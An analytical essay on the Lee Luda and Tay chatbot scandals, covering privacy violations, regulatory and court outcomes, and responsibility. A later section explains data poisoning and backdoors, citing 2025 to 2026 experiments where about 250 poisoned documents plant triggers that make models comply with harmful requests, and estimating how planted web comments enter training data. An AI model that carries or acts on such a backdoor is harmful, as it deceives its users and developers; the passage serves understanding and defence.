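Private chats contain a fair amount of such material. In *Unethical Expressions in Messenger Talks for Interactive Artificial Intelligence*, Go, Nam and Song (2022) found 3,044 unethical expressions in about 1.4 million words of Korean messenger conversations collected by the National Institute of Korean Language in 2019. Most were ordinary swearing, but 172 expressed hatred or discrimination, more than the aggressive and sexual expressions combined. Remarks about nationality and race took up the most words, followed by remarks about gender.

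None of the discriminatory remarks was aimed at the other person in the chat. Go and colleagues explain that when friends of similar age and background talk about food, travel and shopping, they express their dislike of other people without filtering it. The friends often don't regard what they are saying as hateful. In one example, a writer warns a friend never to go to China and adds, over several short messages, that it is really dirty and that even getting water is hard.

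A company that cuts such a conversation into single sentences will store "it's really dirty" as a separate reply. A checker who sees only those words would reasonably approve them. If a user later asks the bot about China, the sentence may score well as a reply, and the bot will repeat the insult. The bot would be just as likely to use the sentence to answer a question about a bathroom.

The study found one discriminatory expression in about every 8,100 words. If messages averaged three words, Luda's 100 million messages would contain around 37,000 such expressions. That average is a guess, and Scatter Lab's cleaning may have removed many of them. But even a tenth of that number would be enough for users to find offensive replies, because Luda had hundreds of thousands of users and some were looking for such replies and posting them online.

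Science of Love collected messages between couples, and Jo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the regulator found Scatter Lab had handled information about people's sex lives. If some of that material reached the database, users who steered Luda toward sex would have received messages that real women had written to their partners.

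Luda's sentences therefore came mainly from people whose chats had passed through Science of Love or Text At. These people hadn't necessarily used the apps themselves. One person could upload a conversation between two people, so a woman's messages may have ended up in the database because her boyfriend wanted dating advice.

The 9.4 billion training messages may have contributed less directly. If people in those chats often reacted to the word "lesbian" with disgust, the model would have learned to give disgusted replies a high score after that word. Even with the worst sentences deleted from the database, the model would still have given the highest score to the most disgusted sentence left.

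### "Another Tay"

Reporters compared Luda with Tay almost at once. Yonhap called it "reminiscent" of Microsoft's bot, and both did attract people who enjoyed making them misbehave. Go and colleagues went further, writing in their introduction that both services had to close because they had learned the unethical expressions that users typed in.

Kim Jong-youn had already denied this in his answers of January 8, saying that Luda would not immediately learn from its conversations with users. He said the company would first attach signals about what was acceptable, then let the bot learn from them gradually. He expected to introduce the first results before the end of March, with hostile messages included in the training material.

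If that schedule was accurate, Luda's users hadn't taught it anything by the time it went offline, less than three weeks after launch and more than two months before the deadline. A person who asked about lesbians on launch day could have received the same answer as someone who asked in January.

Kim Jong-youn had an obvious reason to distance Luda from Tay, so his denial that users had taught Luda its abusive remarks about lesbians isn't conclusive on its own. But the denial reflected badly on Scatter Lab, because it meant the remarks had to come from data the company had chosen. The regulator's findings also support him, since they trace the response database to KakaoTalk messages and don't mention chats with Luda as a source.

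The harassment guides are the best evidence that Luda did learn from its users. Oh describes them as instructions for training Luda to respond to sexual commands, and the people who wrote them may well have believed they were doing that. A user who kept talking about sex would probably have seen the bot respond more readily, but conditioning on context is enough to explain that, and the change wouldn't have carried over to other users. Oh also notes that Luda remembered details from earlier conversations, which could have made the effect last longer for that user.

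None of the reports describes sentences from the guides turning up in a stranger's chat, which would be needed to show that users had taught Luda. Outsiders cannot search the stored messages for the offensive sentences, because Scatter Lab had erased the database by August 2021. When Luda returned in October 2022, it used a model that composed its own sentences instead of relying on stored ones, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

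The comparison with Tay may still be right, though not for the usual reason. When users weren't dictating its replies, Tay may have retrieved them from sentences written before its launch. If so, it produced those replies in much the same way as Luda. The phrase "learned from its users" describes XiaoIce better than Luda, because XiaoIce reused its own chats.

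## Consent and leaked personal details in the Lee Luda case

Scatter Lab faced three separate complaints about its handling of KakaoTalk messages: that it had used people's messages for a purpose they hadn't agreed to, that its bot had shown their details to strangers, and that it had published samples of the data. News reports often called the company's conduct a leak, which describes only some of these complaints.

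Suppose a woman texts her boyfriend, "I'm at my sister's, 14 Mill Lane", and he uploads the chat to Science of Love for dating advice. If Scatter Lab uses her message to build a chatbot, it does so without her consent, even if nobody outside the company reads the message. If the chatbot gives the address to a stranger, that is verbatim leakage, and it would harm her sister even if the couple had consented to the chatbot. If an engineer puts the message in a sample file on a public website, anyone can read it, even if the company never launches a chatbot.

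### The Commission's decision

On April 28, 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900). According to Yonhap, this consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won. It was the first time South Korea had penalized an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. The penalty came to about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 people whose chats the company had used.

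The Commission found eight violations. Jo describes them in enough detail to list:

| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to inform people properly and get their clear consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about sex lives without separate consent |
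| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| Text At and Science of Love | Neither deleted nor separately stored the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Luda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Luda | Used KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them |
| GitHub, a website for sharing code | Published information that could identify people |

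Scatter Lab argued that users had consented because the terms they accepted when logging in to the two apps listed "new service development" among the uses of their data. The Commission decided that logging in under those terms was not explicit consent to Luda, because nobody could have expected from that phrase that the company would use their private messages to build a chatbot that would talk with them. Kim, in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, criticized the company for notifying users that it would use their data without giving them a choice.

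The phrase "new service" covers anything a company doesn't already do. Someone who uploaded a chat for dating advice might reasonably have expected it to mean a better dating app. Scatter Lab could have asked people again once it had the idea for Luda, even if it couldn't have described the chatbot when it released Science of Love in 2016, years earlier.

Scatter Lab also had another legal option. In a note on the decision, *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), the Korean law firm Shin & Kim pointed out that the country's privacy law lets companies pseudonymize data, which means removing or replacing the details that identify someone, to develop new services. So the purpose that was too vague for valid consent might have been acceptable if Scatter Lab had first pseudonymized the messages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the company had made no effort to delete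 or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training.

The Commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed and that the debate had been more intense than ever before. The findings about children must have been easier to reach, since Scatter Lab set no age limit for its services. The Commission counted 48,000 children under 14 on Text At, 120,000 on Science of Love and 39,000 on Luda. The total is 207,000, although a child who used two of the services may be counted twice. The children on Luda differed from the rest because they talked to the bot and probably didn't supply its sentences. After the decision, Scatter Lab said it would restrict its services for children under 14.

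### Did Luda give out real addresses?

Kim wrote that the misuse of the chats came to light because Luda had begun giving out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. But none of the eight violations, as Jo describes them, is about the bot revealing someone's details in a reply.

The claim is plausible because of how retrieval works. If a user asks "Where do you live?", a stored sentence with an address in it is likely to score well, since people answer that question with an address. Couples also send each other account numbers so that one can repay the other for dinner. Unless Scatter Lab's staff wrote the reply, any account number Luda gave had been typed into KakaoTalk by somebody.

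It is much harder to tell whose address or account number the chatbot gave out. A user who receives "14 Mill Lane" can look up the street, but the address might belong to whoever wrote the original message, her sister or a restaurant. To confirm a leak, someone would have to find that message and ask the people in the chat. Kim's article gives no example of a leaked address or account number and doesn't mention anyone checking one.

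The Commission established that personal details remained in the training messages, but Luda's replies came from the response database. That database drew on the same two apps, so some of its messages probably contained similar details, though Scatter Lab's staff may have removed the obvious ones.

The law firm Shin & Kim describes one violation as sharing chats from the response database without pseudonymizing them. This probably refers to the files on GitHub rather than to messages Luda sent its users, because the Future of Privacy Forum and Jo both connect the rule on pseudonymized data to those files and give details of them. Luda probably also gave real personal details to strangers, but there is no reliable figure for how often.

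### The other person in the chat

The person who uploaded a chat to Science of Love had at least accepted the app's terms. The partner may never have seen them, and Kim noted that Scatter Lab did not get the partner's consent.

A better consent form wouldn't have solved this, because the woman's boyfriend would have been the one to read and accept it. She would still have known nothing about Luda, and she had no account that she could have closed. If each of the 600,000 users uploaded one chat with a partner who used neither app, Scatter Lab held messages from another 600,000 people. The real number could be lower, because some couples both used the apps, or higher, because some users uploaded several chats.

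In the company's favor, people often show their partners' messages to friends, and hardly anyone thinks the friend needs written permission. An app that reads a chat once and gives advice is doing something fairly similar. Storing a woman's messages to her boyfriend for years and sending them to strangers under another woman's name is very different, and her boyfriend had no right to agree to it for her.

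Scatter Lab could have solved part of the problem by using only the uploader's own messages in the response database, which held only single sentences. The same restriction would not have worked for training the model, which required messages paired with their replies, because in a two-person chat those usually come from different people. Even the uploader's own messages would have mentioned others, such as the sister on Mill Lane.

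### What remains after the names are gone

The clearest case of disclosure happened on GitHub, not in Luda's replies. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages there, where other developers could download them. The files went up more than a year before Luda's launch, so its users can't have caused this disclosure.

Someone had tried to remove identifying details from the messages, but they still contained 22 first names without surnames, 34 locations, people's gender, and whether the people in the chat were friends or a couple. The Commission decided that these details could identify someone, and that Scatter Lab had therefore broken the rule against including such information in pseudonymized data given to third parties.

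Accounts conflict on how specific the locations were. The Future of Privacy Forum says they left out the district and neighborhood, while Jo says they included them. Those details would make a person easier to identify, since a common first name fits thousands of people in Seoul but perhaps only a few dozen in one neighborhood.

A few harmless details can identify someone together. Suppose that Eastmere, the invented town from earlier, has 40,000 inhabitants, that 7 percent are women in their twenties, that one in a hundred of those women is called Mina, and that one in thirty has a boyfriend who works at the hospital. If these facts are independent of one another, the expected number of people who match all of them is

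$$40{,}000 \times 0.07 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.9$$

or about one person. A chat that mentions the town, her first name and her boyfriend's shifts at the hospital has probably identified her without a surname or a phone number. Her former boyfriend would need even less and might recognize her from a nickname or a complaint about her mother.

Korean judges have considered a simpler case of the same problem. A member of the National Assembly gave an animal rights group a government list of dog farms after blanking out all but the first character of each farm's name. Ahn reported in *전국 개농장 지도에 항의전화 쏟아졌다…법원 “가명 처리 개농장 국감 자료도 개인정보 유출* that the group worked out the real names and put the farms on a public map. An appeal court ruled that the list was still personal information because most of the farms were named after their owners and the list still showed the addresses.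 It upheld damages of 100,000 won for each of the 20 owners who sued. The group has appealed to the Supreme Court.

Personal details are hard to remove from private conversations. A program can search for phone numbers because they have a fixed format, but it can't find every remark that would identify someone to a reader who already knows something about them. The context can also reveal more than the fact itself. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot that they have HIV and, because they are asking for advice, explains that they got it from injecting drugs. The paper also cites reporters who looked at chats that Meta's contract workers were reviewing and identified at least one of the people in them.

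Scatter Lab argued that Luda's database held only separate, independent sentences. This is partly persuasive, because splitting a chat into sentences separates a user's name from her boyfriend's job, and a stranger who receives one sentence can't easily find the others. But splitting doesn't protect someone whose full address appears in a single sentence.

### The civil suit

People whose messages Scatter Lab had used began organizing a lawsuit within days of Luda's suspension. Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 of them had signed up on a website for joint lawsuits by the evening of January 21, 2021. The judgment came more than four years later.

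The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on June 12, 2025. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. Scatter Lab had argued that it might not need consent because it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently, and because training the model was "scientific research", which the law exempts. The court rejected both arguments.

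The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won (roughly $73 to $290) per person. Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025). Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under appeal, and no decision on the appeal seems to have been published since.

These are small sums for one person, but the upper end is high for South Korea. In May 2026, Asia Today's *개인정보 유출 사고 위자료 ‘10만원’ 공식화* described 100,000 won as a common award after large data leaks, including those at three credit card companies in 2014. The article covered a case against Modetour, a travel agency from which hackers had stolen the details of about 3.06 million people. The appeal court kept the award at 100,000 won, partly because it did not consider the stolen details closely connected to people's private lives. Messages between couples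 clearly are, which may explain why some of the people who sued Scatter Lab got four times as much.

If 300 people each received the maximum, Scatter Lab would owe 120 million won, more than the Commission's penalty. If all 600,000 users had sued and received the minimum, it would owe 60 billion won, nearly ten times the investment it had raised. Most people don't sue, since a lawyer can cost more than the minimum award of 100,000 won.

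### Training on chats today

Training chatbots on users' conversations, which Scatter Lab did in secret or nearly so, is now routine and mostly disclosed. King and colleagues read 28 documents, including privacy policies and help pages, from six large American developers and concluded that all six appear to train their models on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot because the company's written policies don't mention the subject.

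Most of the policies date from May 2025, but the study includes a later change at Anthropic. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained its Claude models on people's chats only if they had explicitly agreed. It now trains on the chats of anyone who hasn't opted out, and keeps those chats for five years instead of thirty days. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) still warned readers about the new default in April 2026.

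| Developer | Clear way to opt out of training | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

The table follows the study's coding, but some of the answers are less clear-cut than it suggests. According to the study's text, Google, like Meta, doesn't offer a clear way to opt out. All six also appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Business customers generally get better terms. For example, OpenAI doesn't train on organizations' chats unless the organizations opt in.

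These developers have a better case than Scatter Lab had. People who talk to a chatbot can more easily foresee that the company will use their conversations to improve it than people who asked for dating advice could foresee that their messages would be used to build Luda. The case is weaker when a company uses data from one product to train another. Microsoft uses data from its search engine and news site for AI training, and Meta uses posts and photos from its social networks, though it says it excludes private messages.

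A default also requires users to do very little, which was part of the Commission's objection to Scatter Lab. If logging in to Science of Love was not explicit consent, failing to find a setting in a menu doesn't seem to be either. King and colleagues judged the policies mainly by California's privacy law, which gives people certain rights over their data but doesn't forbid companies from collecting it. The same default could therefore be legal in California but violate South Korean law.

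Companies are also finding new uses for chats. *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) describes plans by Meta and OpenAI to target advertising with data from their AI products, and a lawsuit against Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. The suit alleges that Perplexity passed complete chat transcripts to Google and Meta, even from its "Incognito" mode. A court has yet to decide the case, but if the allegations are true, Perplexity's conduct was closer to publishing the messages on GitHub than to training a model on them.

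OpenAI also made users' chats available to search engines when people used a feature to share them with someone else. It removed the feature after a public backlash. These users had chosen to share their chats, but many had presumably meant only to send a link to a friend.

The risk of verbatim leakage has changed more than the question of consent, because today's large chatbots compose their answers. They have no response database from which to copy an address. But a model that composes text can still reproduce a sentence from its training data. It writes in small pieces called tokens, and the probability that it produces a particular sentence of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token, given the ones before it:

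$$P(\text{sentence}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If a twelve-token sentence contains someone's address and training has raised the probability of each token to 0.95, the model will produce the whole sentence about 54 percent of the time when someone asks the right question. At 0.5 per token, it will do so about once in 4,096 attempts, so if a million people each ask once, about 244 of them will get the address. A sentence that occurs many times in the training data is more likely to reach 0.95 per token, because every copy raises the probabilities.

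Developers can reduce the risk before training or afterwards. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other sensitive details from chats before training on them, and it was the only one of the six whose policies described doing this. Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data they may have picked up. Removing a phone number before training is safer, because a model that has only been trained not to repeat the number may still reveal it in response to the right prompt.

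## Attack or foreseeable misuse: who answers for a bot that learns

Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed Tay's failure on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Many critics replied that Microsoft should have expected it. Knowing what the users did to the bot helps in judging between these views, because "attack" can mean anything from a practical joke to a lasting change in how the bot treats everyone.

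### What counts as data poisoning

The lasting kind is *data poisoning*, which means deliberately adding material to something a system learns from, such as its training data, its response database or its users' ratings, in order to change its later behavior.

Researchers often study a form of poisoning called a *backdoor*. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who alters some of the training data so that a model misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the problem.

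Suppose that four people talk to a bot that saves some of its users' sentences for later replies. Ada types "repeat after me" and then "People from Eastmere are vermin", and the bot posts the sentence without saving it. She has tricked the bot into one bad reply. (People call it *jailbreaking* when such a trick gets a modern chatbot to break its rules.)

Suppose Ben sends a chatbot the same sentence two hundred times, hoping it will repeat it to strangers next week. This is poisoning only if the bot saves the sentence; otherwise it is a failed attempt. Cleo insults the town of Eastmere to see how the bot will answer, then posts the funniest reply online. Dan, who comes from a rival town, dislikes people from Eastmere and mentions it while chatting about his day. Cleo was teasing the bot and Dan was using it normally, but if the bot saves what they wrote, it may repeat their sentences to strangers,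 just as it may repeat Ben's.

Ben deserves more blame than Dan, but the company has to delete both men's remarks. If it looks only for malicious users, it will catch Ben but leave Dan's remark in the database.

### Was either bot poisoned?

None of Tay's tweets is a confirmed case of poisoning. Users got the "repeat after me" tweets and the captions on Hitler's photograph with tricks like Ada's. Tay's short answers about the Holocaust and genocide may have been stock replies to leading questions.

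The remark about Ricky Gervais is a better candidate for poisoning. If Tay picked up its interest in Hitler from that afternoon's messages, and some of the senders wanted it to, then those senders poisoned it, but neither condition has been shown. Many of the people on /pol/ seem to have wanted a funny screenshot, as Cleo did. If Tay instead took the remark from old public posts, the people who wrote them had never heard of the bot, so its data would have been toxic but not poisoned.

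Tay's users apparently found a "repeat after me" command that Microsoft had built in. From the outside it looks like a backdoor, since a fixed phrase got the bot to post things it otherwise avoided, but an attacker creates a backdoor by planting the phrase in the training data.

There is no known case of anyone successfully poisoning Lee Luda. The women whose sentences it sent to strangers had written them to people they knew. The harassers who published guides to "training" Luda may have been trying to poison it, but the bot apparently wasn't learning from its chats. They might have had more success later, because Scatter Lab planned to train it on hostile messages labeled as unacceptable. Any messages its staff mislabeled would have taught the bot the opposite of what the company intended.

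"Attack" is a fairer word than "poisoning" for what happened to Tay. Exploiting a badly protected feature is an attack even if the system learns nothing from it, so Peter Lee's claim that people had exploited a vulnerability could be true whether or not Tay learned from them.

### The case for Microsoft

Microsoft had prepared for abuse. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes Lee's apology, in which he wrote that the company had done a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users in China, according to Lee's figure in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. It had launched a similar bot, Rinna, in Japan in 2015 without a comparable scandal. The company could reasonably have thought it knew how people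 treated such bots.

The trolls were also somewhat organized, and posted instructions for the "repeat after me" command within minutes of its discovery. Microsoft took Tay offline the same night, and Peter Lee accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Some bot makers would accept less responsibility. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, recalled a symposium talk by Tony Veale, who made Twitter bots and insisted that anyone who thought he was responsible for them didn't understand agency. Bryson thought Microsoft should have known better, given the established state of the art, but credited it for owning its mistake.

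Microsoft's defense is weak where it calls the abuse "coordinated", because one person acting alone could make Tay repeat a sentence. The thread on /pol/ brought more people to the bot and made the abuse more frequent, but when a bot has many thousands of users, someone will try this even on an ordinary day.

Users' rudeness to chatbots was also known before Tay. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by De Angeli and colleagues, who found that people talking to computer agents tended to dominate them, be rude to them and treat them as stupid. When choosing XiaoIce's persona, Microsoft's own staff had sorted chatbot users by whether they swore and bullied. MIT Technology Review wrote at the time that the behavior Tay met on Twitter "should surprise nobody at Microsoft".

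Lee seems to have accepted part of this criticism. According to Fortune, he promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent". That suggests the company had tested Tay more thoroughly for ordinary conversation than for attacks by people determined to embarrass it.

### Why XiaoIce stayed out of trouble

The comparison with XiaoIce seems to put the blame on Tay's users, though the two bots differed in much more than how their users behaved. Microsoft used similar technology in China and the United States, and only the American bot became a scandal. Neff and Nagy draw roughly this contrast, writing that functionally similar code became a "racist sociopath" among American users and remained well behaved in China.

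Tay's tweets were public, while Neff and Nagy describe the Chinese networks as less public. XiaoIce had held more than 10 billion conversations by 2016. If one in a million had contained something vile, that would have been about 10,000 conversations. Only one user would have seen each one in a private chat, and that user might have requested the vile content. The lack of a scandal is therefore weak evidence that XiaoIce's replies were clean.

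Privacy can't be the whole explanation. XiaoIce also ran on Sina Weibo, where people post publicly much as they do on Twitter. Luda's chats were private, but users' screenshots still caused a scandal within three weeks.

People who talked to XiaoIce probably wanted something different from those who talked to Tay. Many turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, according to reporting that Neff and Nagy cite, so they had little reason to ruin a companion they relied on. Tay attracted people from /pol/ on its first afternoon, and they were rewarded with an audience.

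Microsoft launched XiaoIce in 2014, so by the time of the comparison its staff had also had nearly two years to find and fix problems, compared with sixteen hours for Tay. A fairer comparison would use XiaoIce's first day, when far fewer people knew about it.

Censorship may have helped too. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, whom Santa Clara University quotes, pointed out that XiaoIce operates in a very different environment from Tay's. Chinese platforms remove banned political and sexual material, and people can get into trouble for posting it, so there might have been fewer trolls and a smaller audience for them. But rules that protect the government from criticism don't necessarily stop insults about women or foreigners. It is hard to say how much censorship contributed without seeing what XiaoIce's users wrote and what the platforms deleted.

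Microsoft had the data for a better test of how much Tay's public audience mattered, because Tay also ran on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Comparing its replies there with its tweets from the same day would have kept the country, software and persona constant. If Tay was just as abusive on Kik, the public audience mattered less than people thought. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

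The XiaoIce comparison also suggests that learning from users does not alone explain Tay's failure. XiaoIce reused its own chats on a large scale, after filtering, for years without a public collapse like Tay's.

### How a few people can supply much of the data

Microsoft blamed a "subset" of Tay's users. A small subset can have a large influence if the bot learns equally from every message, because some people send many more messages than others. Let *f* be the fraction of users who are trolls, and suppose each troll sends *k* times as many messages as each other user. The trolls' share of all messages is then

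$$\text{share} = \frac{fk}{fk + (1-f)}$$

If trolls are 1 percent of users and each sends 50 times as many messages as an ordinary user, they send 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34 percent, of all messages. This takes little effort. If an ordinary user sends five messages during a sixteen-hour launch day, each troll has to send 250, or about one every four minutes. These figures are invented, since nobody outside Microsoft knows how many messages each of Tay's users sent.

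On a particular subject, the trolls' share can be much higher. Suppose half of their messages mention Hitler, compared with one in a hundred of everyone else's. For every 100 users, the trolls then send 25 messages about Hitler and everyone else sends about one. The trolls are 1 percent of the users but supply 96 percent of the messages about Hitler that the bot could learn from. Thousands of pleasant conversations about films and homework wouldn't help much, because they don't mention him.

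The company can reduce this by limiting how much the bot learns from any one account. If it counts at most ten times as many messages from each account as an ordinary user sends, the trolls' share of the messages falls from 34 percent to about 9 percent. But the limit also affects enthusiastic users who mean no harm, and trolls can open more accounts. Separating trolls from helpful users is harder, and the same problem arises when a bot learns from ratings.

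### The 2025 poisoning experiments

Some kinds of poisoning require far less than a third of the data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

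Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, then a made-up trigger word, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing how improbable the model's output was with and without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

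They got similar results when they trained the trigger to cause other behaviors. In one experiment they continued training an existing model so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. In another they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their proportion, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

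The results are strong for this kind of attack, but they don't show that 250 hateful posts could have turned a large model into Tay. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted at the start would survive the safety training developers normally do afterwards. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

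A rare trigger is also probably unusually easy to teach. Clean documents contain no examples of the made-up word followed by sensible text, so nothing in them contradicts the poison. Making a bot hateful to everybody is harder, because ordinary text contains many sentences about women or the Holocaust, and these would pull the model away from what the attacker wanted it to say.

Later work suggests that the number isn't quite constant either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used poisoned examples to teach models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the attack still worked about half the time even with as many as 400,000 clean ones added. With 500, adding enough clean data weakened it. Surprisingly, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own had no effect, and mixing in clean data could make the attack more effective.

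An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up there. They simulated the attack instead of posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of sampled pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9 percent survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those then survived the developers' filters. The chance for a page chosen at random is the product:

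$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which a program that posts comments automatically could do far more easily than a person. Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favored one company over a rival, and the models' preferences shifted. After the models had also learned to follow instructions, the larger ones kept less than 15 percent of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40 percent.

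Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into the training data, more than the number of documents needed. A chatbot that learns directly from its conversations removes most of that difficulty, because anyone who can talk to it can add to its data. A company running such a bot shouldn't count on decent users to outweigh the abusive ones.

### The burden of care

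Miller and colleagues make the best-known argument that Microsoft should have expected trouble whatever its users intended. They define *learning software* as software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and argue that such software creates duties that other software does not.

Their argument starts from the way a company normally finishes a program, tests it against a specification and leaves it unchanged while people use it. When something goes wrong, somebody at the company can usually trace the error to the code. Learning software keeps changing after its release, and it often relies on a neural network that even its developers don't fully understand, so even the most competent developers can't be confident about how it will behave.

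In their view, learning software therefore always has the kind of vulnerability that Lee described. Developers may be unable to predict a particular failure, but they can predict that the software will do something unexpected. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" for anyone who releases it. They call the resulting duty an additional burden of care.

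"Why We Should Have Seen That Coming", a 2017 paper on Tay, would require developers to control what the software first learns from, test it for longer before release, and be unusually open about what they don't know. It also calls for better laws and something like the review boards that approve university research on people. The paper argues that such a board would probably have objected to Tay. In a properly controlled experiment, Microsoft would have recruited volunteers, regulated what they could say to the bot and recorded how it changed.

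The argument depends on Tay having changed its own program during use, which nobody has shown. If the bot mostly retrieved old sentences and repeated new ones on command, it wasn't learning software by the paper's definition. That weakens the paper as an account of Tay, but it hardly helps Microsoft, which would have had a better excuse if Tay had changed in ways nobody could predict. A built-in command behaves the same way every time it is tested, so an employee could have found the problem by typing "repeat after me" and something offensive.

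Luda is an even clearer problem for the definition. Its model apparently didn't change during its three weeks online, so under it Scatter Lab would have owed users only ordinary care. But the company was about to send people sentences its staff hadn't written and mostly hadn't read. It makes more sense to apply the additional burden to any bot that passes on strangers' words, whether or not it learns while people use it.

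The demand for close monitoring applies to either kind of bot. Miller and colleagues argue that if people had watched Tay closely during its first 24 hours, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets. The attackers wouldn't have known whether they were succeeding and would have lost their audience. This would have required staff to approve replies before Tay posted them. Tay posted too fast for that, so Microsoft would have needed a much slower bot or a much smaller launch, and it could have done either.

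Even less strict monitoring would have helped. Tay seems to have kept posting for more than four hours after the instructions for "repeat after me" appeared on /pol/, which at its average rate would be about 25,000 tweets. An employee reading the forum, or just the replies to Tay's account, could have seen what was happening and switched off the command. Miller and colleagues also wonder whether Microsoft was responding to the tweets or to complaints about them, which its statements don't make clear.

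As an alternative to Tay, they recommend Candid, a social media app whose software learned to classify people's posts and held back the negative ones. The software could learn about conversation without saying anything in public. Candid may well have been safer, but it couldn't keep users company or tell them jokes, so it wouldn't have been much use to a business that wanted a chatbot.

### Whom people blamed

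Neff and Nagy studied what people on Twitter thought had gone wrong with Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user. The tweets were posted between March 23 and April 6, 2016, with hashtags such as #taytweets. Neff and Nagy read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their separate interpretations to find blind spots.

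Some people saw Tay as a victim of bad company. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, but that a child raised by Twitter becomes a vulgar, racist troll. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it with the killer machines in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy didn't report how common each view was, and people who used the hashtags may not have been typical.

Neff and Nagy find both reactions unsatisfactory. People who see Tay as a victim tend to treat the technology as neutral until bad users corrupt it, while those who see it as a threat tend to forget the people who built and used it. Neff and Nagy propose the term *symbiotic agency* for actions that depend on both a person and a machine. The term describes the dictated tweets well, since neither the user nor the bot could have produced them alone, but it is less useful for deciding who should apologize.

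News reports blamed Twitter users more often than Microsoft. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examined 56 stories from newspapers and technology sites in Spanish and English. Three people classified each story by its main approach, whom it held responsible and whom it described as harmed. Forty percent of the stories held Twitter users responsible, and 17 percent held Microsoft responsible. About a third described an organized attack, as Microsoft's Peter Lee had.

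A third of the news stories treated Tay as a person or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed. Only 12 percent, or about seven stories, counted women or ethnic and religious minorities among those harmed, although the offensive tweets were about them. These percentages may not apply to the press in general, because the sample is small, favors outlets popular in Spain and, by the paper's description, starts in April, after the first week of coverage.

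Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that everyone involved shares responsibility for Tay's behavior, but that only the people who developed and released the bot must account for that behavior, by explaining what happened and taking on duties for the future. They argue that users should answer for their own messages but not for Tay's.

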